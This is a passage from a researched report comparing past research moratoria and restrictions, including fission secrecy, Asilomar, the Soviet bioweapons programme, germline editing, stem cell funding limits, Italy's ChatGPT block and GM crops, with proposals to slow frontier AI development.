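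Szilard's campaign for secrecy hurt him at Columbia, where Rabi warned him that holding out alone could make his position impossible. But it didn't ruin him, and he was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project from 1942 to 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

### What the silence revealed and what it hid

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on fission had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells this story and adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a similar claim that the lack of any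 American response to an earlier Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb. The blog also offers a more ordinary explanation for the lack of response, that Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler.

Flyorov's letter may have helped persuade Stalin to act, but spies probably mattered more than Flyorov's deduction. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports with making the Kremlin take its nuclear scientists more seriously. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes what happened in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the army was busy defending the capital, so nothing happened. After more information arrived, some of it about German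 work, Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942.

The Soviets had learned more from published research than they did from its absence. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium an explosion would need, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, built on it, and by 1941 they had estimated the amount at about 10 kilograms. All Flyorov could learn from the lack of papers in the journals was that a project probably existed.

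The most famous secret concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi's team measured carbon's absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but he gave in when the head of his department asked. German physicists later measured much higher absorption, abandoned graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thought publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

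*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes that less likely. It recalculates the wartime results with modern data and finds that the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, mainly because it contained more boron. The figures were 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how readily an atom captures a neutron) for the German graphite, 4.1 for the American and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Walther Bothe, who made the German measurement in January 1941, blamed the carbon itself. But a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later. The army officials who rejected graphite in February 1942 knew about the boron, but thought it practically impossible to make purer graphite.

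American firms made the pure carbon from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, whereas Germany was short of coke even for making steel. If Fermi had published, German physicists might have searched sooner and harder for pure carbon, but they would still have lacked the coke. Turner's idea about plutonium did not stay exclusive for long either, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea in Germany that July.

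Secrecy also kept the Americans from learning that Germany had nearly given up on building a bomb. In 1942 the German army handed its uranium research to the education ministry because the army did not expect the research to decide the war, but fear of a German bomb drove the American project for two more years.

The Americans who carried on included the people who had worried most, so the work was not left mainly to careless people. They checked at least one extreme risk before the first test, calculating whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluding that it could not. Soviet scientists believed that Beria might have them shot or imprisoned if their first test failed, a threat unlikely to encourage caution. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that they also felt less responsible for the bomb because the Americans had built and used one first.

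### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Biologists had more success holding back research on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

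In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. The signatories acknowledged that the danger was only potential. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing rules, and they called for an international meeting.

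As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories around the world complied. It helped that the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the most important technique, so nobody could accuse them of trying to stop a rival. The requested pause was also narrow and short, since most other genetic research continued and the meeting was only seven months away.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the postponed work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment.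 They applied to researchers with NIH funding, while companies could choose whether to follow them.

That same summer Harvard's plan for a moderately high-containment laboratory set off a fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard scientists opposed it, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, held televised hearings and warned of incurable diseases and monsters. The city council asked for a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field. After months of testimony the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance to that effect. The dispute evidently did not drive the industry away, since the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

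The guidelines did lead to some evasion. Researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene took its materials to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it could not get access to a suitable laboratory at home. The company Genentech and its academic partners cloned the human gene first by using an artificial copy, which the guidelines did not cover. These scientists were competing hard, but they mostly looked for legal ways around the rules, and nobody is known to have fallen ill as a result.

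A worse exception was secret at the time. While Soviet biologists were attending Asilomar, their government was starting to apply the same techniques to weapons. The organisers had left deliberate misuse off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright has argued that by treating the issue as laboratory safety, scientists kept control of it and avoided broader questions about what the technology was for.

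Several signatories came to regret the letter. Watson soon said publicly that the danger had been imaginary and that he should not have signed. In 1977 Cohen complained in *Science* that people had mistaken a precaution for evidence of a real hazard. Members of Congress had by then introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Biologists spent much of that year lobbying against the bills, and none became law. This backlash was unusual because the public and politicians took the warning more seriously than the scientists who had issued it wanted.

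Others defended what they had done. Berg argued decades later that by raising the alarm themselves, scientists had earned enough trust to avoid harsh legislation. Nobody can know what Congress would have done if they had stayed silent. Berg's standing clearly survived, since he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980. His co-signatories David Baltimore and Daniel Nathans had also won Nobel Prizes by then.

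The restrictions could end because researchers found ways to test the danger. In the late 1970s an NIH team working in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, and the bacteria were far less dangerous than the virus. Results like these led the NIH to relax its guidelines in stages from 1979. The letter had delayed a small part of the field for less than a year, although the later rules delayed some work for longer.

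### Biological weapons after the 1972 convention

Bill Joy's main example of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. They also feared that poorer states might copy them. The United States destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main weapons laboratory into a cancer research centre. Britain had already given up its programme.

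The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allows defensive research, and it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft and signed the treaty, then began the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who defected in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. Its researchers tried to make plague, anthrax and other diseases harder to treat.

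The new Soviet programme had causes of its own, although it looks like an example of the selection worry, because the governments that kept their word stopped while one that broke it carried on. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In their 2012 history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how an ambitious biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed to catch up in genetic engineering. Weapons work was a good way to get money for molecular biology, which Stalin's favoured biologist, Trofim Lysenko, had crippled for a generation.

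Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, suggested in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret weapons work. If so, American restraint failed to reassure the Soviets partly because another part of the US government was leading them to doubt it. Inspections might have shown them that the restraint was real, just as monitoring supports restraint in the models where rivals react to each other.

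The programme was careless as well as secret. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Alibek heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. In 1988 a scientist at another Soviet institute caught Marburg virus from an accidental needle prick and died. By Alibek's account, his colleagues recovered the virus from his body, found it more potent and adopted it for weapons.

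The American biologist Matthew Meselson had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons. In the 1980s he trusted Soviet doctors who blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He called their explanation plausible, and critics thought him naive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city to investigate. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on the day anthrax leaked from it, and that livestock had died further along the same line. His reputation suffered more from his misjudgement of the outbreak than from his call for a ban, and it recovered when he corrected the mistake.

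Western intelligence did not understand the scale of Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the program's directors, defected in 1989. By then the program had been running for about fifteen years. Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a broad ban would drive work underground partly fits this case, since the work was secret, but the people doing it worked for a superpower that had signed the bioweapons ban.

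### Human germline editing

Editing the human germline means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a child and its descendants inherit the change. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier after 2012. Early in 2015 two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg and Baltimore, published appeals for restraint. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to make babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. The organisers approved of laboratory research and didn't call their position a moratorium.

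He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He edited embryos to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and in 2018 twin girls were born from two of them. A journalist discovered the project that November, days before a second summit in Hong Kong, where He had to defend it to an angry audience. A third child was born the following year.

His work was premature and poorly done. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls did not need the edit. The changes did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and some cells may not have been edited. He recruited couples through a misleading consent form, and a Chinese court found that his team had forged ethical approval documents. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two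 colleagues lighter sentences.

He fits the image of the less careful researcher who carries on while others hold back. But he wasn't replacing anyone, since no careful team had been about to do the same thing and then withdrawn. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some had told him they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm. They had no obvious authority to report him to, and some felt bound by confidentiality. A moratorium endorsed by everyone in the field might have made it easier for them to speak up.

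The scandal strengthened the position of people asking for restraint. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* to call for a global moratorium. They included Berg again and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for CRISPR with Jennifer Doudna, who had helped organise one of the 2015 appeals. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get permission and is not known to have produced a pregnancy.

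In May 2025 two scientific societies and a trade group for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing in humans. The trade group's members treat patients with genetic changes that are not passed on to their children, but another scandal over edited babies could scare investors and regulators away from those treatments too.

New companies moved in the other direction that year. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio said they wanted to prevent disease by editing embryos. In October a third, Preventive, announced nearly $30 million in funding, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among its backers. It promised to do years of laboratory research, publish the results and stop if the technique could not be made safe. American law prevents regulators from considering a trial that would lead to a pregnancy, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked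 at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates.

These companies are far more open than He Jiankui was, and their stated plans are more careful, but their investors will eventually expect a product. For a decade, disapproval kept almost every qualified scientist from making edited babies, when nobody had found a way to profit from it. It is still unclear whether disapproval works as well on a funded company.

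### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. It would not remove the gases that cause warming, and it might disturb rainfall. Critics fear that the mere prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Harvard researchers planned a small outdoor experiment called SCoPEx. A balloon would release at most a couple of kilograms of chalk-like dust about 20 kilometres up, and instruments would measure how it behaved. The team accepted an independent advisory committee and agreed to publish its results. In 2021 it wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Environmental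 groups also objected. The advisory committee recommended a delay so that the team could consult people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

By then an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had gone ahead without consultation. In April 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman released two weather balloons in Mexico. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide and no equipment to check where it burst. The company sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. The Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where. The company defended its launches and kept selling credits.

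Its balloons are far too small to affect the climate, but the case otherwise resembles the sulphate example of the unilateralist's curse. It also seems to support the selection worry, because a university team with outside oversight gave up while a company with almost none went ahead. But Iseman was not competing with Harvard. He said a science-fiction novel had inspired him. He might well have launched his balloons even if SCoPEx had flown.

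Stardust Solutions is a more serious successor. Physicists who had worked for the Israeli state founded it in 2023 to develop a reflective particle and the means to spread it. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in new investment, bringing its total to about $75 million, much more than SCoPEx ever had. Its leaders said they would publish their research and would deploy the system only at the request of governments and under rules that governments set. At that point they had not disclosed what the particle was made of, were seeking patents, and were talking about outdoor tests as early as 2026. Outside scientists, including some who favour research, objected that people would not trust a secret substance owned by investors.

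Cautious scientists returned to research on cooling the climate when a government was willing to pay for it and take responsibility. In May 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, announced about £57 million for this research, including a few small outdoor experiments with public consultation and independent oversight.

The objectors do not seem to have lost credibility. Hundreds of academics have signed a call for governments to agree never to use solar geoengineering. If anything, the researchers have had a harder time, and some have received threats from people who believe that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. Tennessee and Florida have since banned solar geoengineering, in campaigns that drew partly on such beliefs. The original critics gained allies whose reasons most of them reject. The laws make no exception for cautious experiments that might have shown whether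 the technology is dangerous.

### How far AI resembles these cases

AI differs from all five in at least one important respect. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| | Cost | What outsiders can see | Who is able to do it | Commercial value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–42 | Low for experiments, enormous for a bomb | Publications, later huge factories | A few laboratories, then a few governments | Hoped-for nuclear power |
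| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Low | Publications and grant applications | Many university laboratories | Almost none yet |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moderate for a state | Very little, since vaccine plants use similar equipment | Many governments | None |
| Germline editing | Low | Little until a birth | Many fertility clinics with expert help | Small so far |
| Solar geoengineering | Trivial for a balloon, billions a year to cool the planet | A balloon is easy to miss, a large programme is not | Anyone on a tiny scale, a few dozen states on a large one | Small without a government buyer |
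| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | Data centres, but not what runs inside them | A small number of companies | Enormous |

Frontier AI is closest in cost to the atomic bomb. A lone researcher with a modest laboratory could edit an embryo but not train a frontier model, so a single defector like He Jiankui is a smaller problem for AI. But copying costs far less than inventing. Khariton told Holloway that the first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design because the scientists were under pressure to build one quickly. A company that stops advancing also stops producing results for rivals to imitate or steal. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima, which supports Brian Tomasik's guess that followers feel less pressure when the leader slows down.

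Inspectors can find a large data centre by its buildings and electricity supply, much as they could find a uranium factory. But they can't tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and Biopreparat's fermenters posed the same problem. An agreement that didn't let inspectors inside would therefore have the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies could deny rivals a useful method by not publishing it, but rivals might notice a sudden silence on one subject and work out where to look, as Flyorov did.

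The small number of leading AI companies should make an agreement easier, though two laboratories were enough to make Szilard's attempt fail. Joliot refused, despite arguments and friendship, because he could not be sure that others would keep their promise and he had a lot to lose if they broke it. There were more biologists involved in 1974, but they had less at stake. The field's own leaders asked them to give up a few experiments for a few months, and they could expect to resume.

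They also acted before there was an industry. Two years after signing the letter, Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. A similar appeal five years after the letter would have had to persuade shareholders as well as professors. AI companies already have customers, investors and debts that depend on new models. None of the five cases involved a voluntary halt to a technology that was earning its developers billions of dollars. The closest case is the gene therapy industry's support for a moratorium on edited babies, which concerned something its members did not sell.

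## Measured effects of restrictions on where research is done

Histories of earlier moratoria can show who continued the research, but they seldom show how much of it stopped or moved. A few economists and sociologists have tried to measure this by comparing restricted research with similar unrestricted research. They have most closely studied the restriction President George W. Bush placed on human embryonic stem cell research in 2001.

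### American stem cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable to medicine, but extracting them destroys the embryo. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells, each descended from one embryo), but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund both. In one sense the policy expanded federal funding, because the Clinton administration had invited grant proposals but never funded any. Many biologists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more.

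*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates the policy's effect by comparing stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that the policy did not cover. Both fields began growing quickly in 1998 with Americans in the lead, and laboratories could not easily switch from one to the other. The comparison was needed because other countries were catching up in most of science anyway, so counting American papers before and after 2001 would not isolate the policy's effect.

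They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and 51 important papers on RNA interference. For each one, they counted the papers that cited it every year up to 2007 and sorted these by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. American papers citing the stem cell work might fall behind foreign ones simply because science was spreading to other countries. But if they fell further behind than American papers did in RNA interference, the policy was a likely reason.

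By this measure, American follow-on research was 51 per cent below its expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 it averaged 29 per cent below, though by 2007 the gap was too small to detect.

The 2001 figure is suspicious because a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so scientists had started most of that year's papers before Bush announced the policy. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election had already put researchers off. But the result was not settled until December 2000, which left little time for the uncertainty to affect the next year's papers. If something else caused part of the early drop, the later figures may also overstate the policy's effect.

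Research at the 25 leading American universities dropped in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Rich universities could replace federal money with gifts. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept forbidden research in separate laboratories so that no federal grant paid for it. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants for research projects came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

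Foreign partners also helped. Papers with only American authors declined most, while those Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect. A Harvard team had taken its insulin experiment to Britain in 1978 for similar reasons, but in the 2000s the Americans could often stay home while a partner abroad did the work their grants would not cover.

### An early alarm and a later view

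Early counts of human embryonic stem cell papers looked worse for the United States than later ones. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers up to the end of 2004 that had used the cells or created new lines. After 2002, American laboratories published significantly fewer of these papers than foreign laboratories did, and they warned of trouble ahead for American stem cell science. Levine (2008) noted that his own earlier comparison had also found the United States lagging.

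The other results were less gloomy. Of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were American, so American newcomers were not avoiding the field. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or created lines that the government had not approved, and much of that work was done abroad or with foreign partners. Two-thirds of all the papers used lines from Wisconsin, and even foreign scientists who were free to use any lines relied heavily on the ones Bush had allowed.

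The same search found 1,392 articles, but fewer than one in ten had used the cells in original research. Many scientists cite a stem cell breakthrough without growing any stem cells, so a fall in citations is only a rough sign of a fall in experiments.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications up to 2010 and concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the American total. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers. A paper with authors in several countries counts for each country, and the table omits a few countries.

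| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

This doesn't really contradict Furman and colleagues. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery and more than 1,800 by 2010, so a slump in the early years barely affects the total. But the recovery may not have lasted. In *The Race Is On* (2012), DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues found that American output slowed relative to foreign laboratories between 2008 and 2010 and then fell. The old policy is not an obvious explanation, because President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, and by then biologists could also make similar cells from adult skin.

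The table also suggests that the kind of restriction matters a lot. Germany, Japan, France and other countries with restrictive rules produced about a quarter of the papers in the comparison fields but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Many of these countries restricted the research itself, whereas Bush only withheld one source of funding. This is a reason to expect a cut in public grants to affect AI development much less than a law restricting it would, especially since private companies already fund most frontier development.

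The creation of new cell lines, the work Bush had most wanted to discourage, made up less than a tenth of the field, so changes in it hardly show in the American total. A 2014 analysis by Moon and Cho, reported by Vakili and colleagues, found that the American share of this work fell relative to the American share of the field as a whole, while permissive countries specialised in it, above all between 2002 and 2005.

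Some researchers in China, India and Brazil told Dominique McMahon, who interviewed them for a doctoral thesis, that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. Tomasik had guessed that those behind the United States would feel less pressure to hurry if it slowed down. These scientists reacted the opposite way, although they were competing for scientific prestige rather than military advantage.

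### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI made changes and the service returned at the end of the month. The block restricted the use of an AI product and didn't stop anyone from developing one, but it is still useful evidence on how quickly people look for ways around a ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University in Australia, studied the ban through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4 per cent. Other measures of their output did not change significantly, and neither did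 any measure among developers without an affiliation. The paper became well known for the finding that Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, which is broader than what it measured.

A larger study did not reproduce the main result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used data on more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant change in overall output. Italian developers did become less likely to close "issues" (reports of bugs and other tasks). But less experienced developers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on faulty code because they couldn't spot the faults, though ChatGPT may simply have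 distracted them.

The evidence of evasion was the same in both papers. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest. The rise averaged 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent. People plainly started looking for a way around the ban within a day or two, but nobody had daily figures on actual use of virtual private networks.

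A developer can get round a block on a website in a few minutes at almost no cost, but to evade a limit on training frontier models, a company needs a large data centre in a country that will host it. The Italian case therefore supports the view that people quickly get round bans on using AI, but it is poor evidence that companies would quickly get round bans on building it.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

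European protest against genetically modified (GM) crops is a better parallel to calls for slowing AI, since campaigners took on a profitable industry and largely won. The first large shipments of GM crops reached Europe in 1996, the year of the mad cow disease scare. That scare and the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 made people suspicious of what scientists and regulators were doing, though neither involved GM food. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own products. The campaigners were often few, and any backlash their demands provoked was far too weak to stop opposition from growing.

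The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. National governments maintained this moratorium without a law, by refusing to vote for approvals. In June 1999, five of them announced that they would keep blocking approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place.

Research declined too, although experimental field trials of GM crops were still legal. A 2003 review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, from a peak of roughly 250 a year. Of the private companies that answered its survey, 61 per cent had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. Companies had little reason to test crops they couldn't sell, and protesters kept destroying the trials.

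Some work on GM crops moved from Europe to the United States. Syngenta, a Swiss company, moved most of its GM research from England to North Carolina in 2004. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the same state in 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. In 2013, Monsanto, an American company, gave up most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

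Company announcements show that some of the lost European research moved elsewhere, but trial counts can't show how much. American regulators were approving around 1,000 field releases a year in the late 1990s and 1,194 in 2002, after which the number averaged about 800 a year. If every lost European trial had moved to the United States, the American total would have risen by fewer than 200 a year, which is well within its normal variation. The two systems also count trials differently.

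By 2018 European farmers were planting about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. These figures cover cultivation rather than research. Europe's refusal kept the crops largely out of its own fields but did not stop farmers elsewhere from growing them.

The cost of approval probably favoured large companies. In 2007 Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated that getting one new type of GM maize through the regulators in its main markets cost between about $6 million and $15 million. Monsanto could afford that much more easily than a university or a small seed company. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow commercially is a maize from Monsanto, the company that campaigners had made their main target. But patents and mergers also concentrated the industry, and a few companies came to dominate it in the United States too,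 where the rules were looser. This history gives some support to Gomez's complaint that AI rules would protect the leading labs, though nobody has separated the effect of regulation from that of other causes.

### AI rules and the location of AI companies

Rules on frontier AI are still too new for a study like the one on stem cells. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies also expected both laws. Furman and colleagues could measure the effect of the Bush policy because its details surprised scientists, but an AI company that disliked the European law had years to adjust before it applied. There are also so few frontier labs that one company's decision to move could determine the result.

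Moving may not help a company much, because the European rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A lab that leaves Paris for Texas still has to comply if it wants European customers. A restriction on research in one place, such as a limit on training runs, would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

Europe was already far behind in producing leading AI models before its AI law came into force in August 2024. Its small share of those models therefore can't be used to measure the law's effect, though people sometimes cite it as proof that regulation drives AI away. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe.

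The closest measurements concern the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and that new app releases fell by half. Strict rules can evidently reduce investment and the number of products, but neither study measured whether research moved from one country to another.

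OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. Researchers could now look for that effect under its successor, SB 53, by using public career profiles to count the AI engineers who leave the state before and after the law, and comparing them with other software engineers there. Because SB 53 is much milder than the bill OpenAI opposed, finding that few engineers left would not show that a stricter law would be harmless.

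### How careful were the people who took over?

Testing the selection worry requires evidence of how much work moved and how much more dangerous it became. Suppose a restriction stops 100 projects in careful laboratories and 40 of them reappear elsewhere. If each of the 40 is now twice as likely to cause an accident, the expected number of accidents still falls by a fifth. It rises only if each is more than two and a half times as likely to cause one as before.

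The stem cell studies don't fully show how much of the lost work was done elsewhere. Furman and colleagues measured American research relative to foreign research, and that ratio falls whether the lost work moves abroad or is never done. None of the studies measured how carefully the research was done.

The limited evidence on how carefully research was done in the countries that gained share is mixed. South Korea produced 5 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 2 or 3 per cent in the comparison fields. Hwang Woo-suk worked there, used eggs from junior members of his team, and claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. *Science* retracted his two main papers in January 2006 because he had faked the results. Britain also had a larger share than in the comparison fields, but a public authority there had to license every project that used human embryos.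 Privately funded laboratories in the United States faced no such federal requirement, so work that moved from one of them to Britain probably came under closer supervision.

Critics of this research objected mainly to destroying embryos, and scientists who gave it up on moral grounds were not necessarily better at preventing accidents or fraud. The worry that AI will lose its most careful researchers assumes that the people most troubled by the work would also do it most safely, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

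The record on GM crops has a similar gap. In 2000, American campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. The lapse was serious, but American regulators had approved StarLink before the European moratorium began, and the company responsible, Aventis, was European. GM foods on the market have not proved more harmful than other foods, so a decline in care might have left no visible damage.

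Inspection reports, accident records and ethics reviews would allow a more direct comparison. For AI, researchers could compare how long companies test their models before release, and how many incidents they report, in places that have and haven't tightened their rules. But companies in places that haven't would often have no duty to report anything, so the data would be scarcest where, if the selection worry is right, the work is most careless.

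## AI companies and staff who refused, left or paused

Several times since 2020, AI companies or their employees have refused a customer, resigned or stopped training a model. Their motives are often hard to judge, but the names of those who continued the work are usually public, so it is easier than in the stem cell studies to examine how careful the replacements were.

### Police facial recognition

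On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon barred the police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law on the subject.

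When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced this, he warned that the country would not necessarily be better off if all the responsible companies gave up the market to those unwilling to take a stand. He said Congress therefore had to act, but it did not pass a law.

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, announced that it would stay in the facial recognition market. It had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without permission so that police could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person online. Its database grew from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to more than 30 billion in 2023. In September 2025, the US immigration enforcement agency ICE gave it a $3.75 million contract.

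Clearview was less scrupulous than the companies that withdrew, but it took over little of their business. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had already used it by January 2020. Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition to any police departments, and the best-known police user of Rekognition was a sheriff's office in Oregon. That office compared suspects with its own jail photographs, which is a different service from Clearview's. The obvious replacements were specialised suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, which had sold to police forces for years.

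The companies that withdrew also may not have had the safest products. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Amazon's software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in 31 per cent of cases, a result that Amazon disputed. Later that year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ranked an NEC algorithm among the most accurate it had tested. But police can still use a good algorithm carelessly. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after relying on a match from DataWorks Plus, another specialised supplier.

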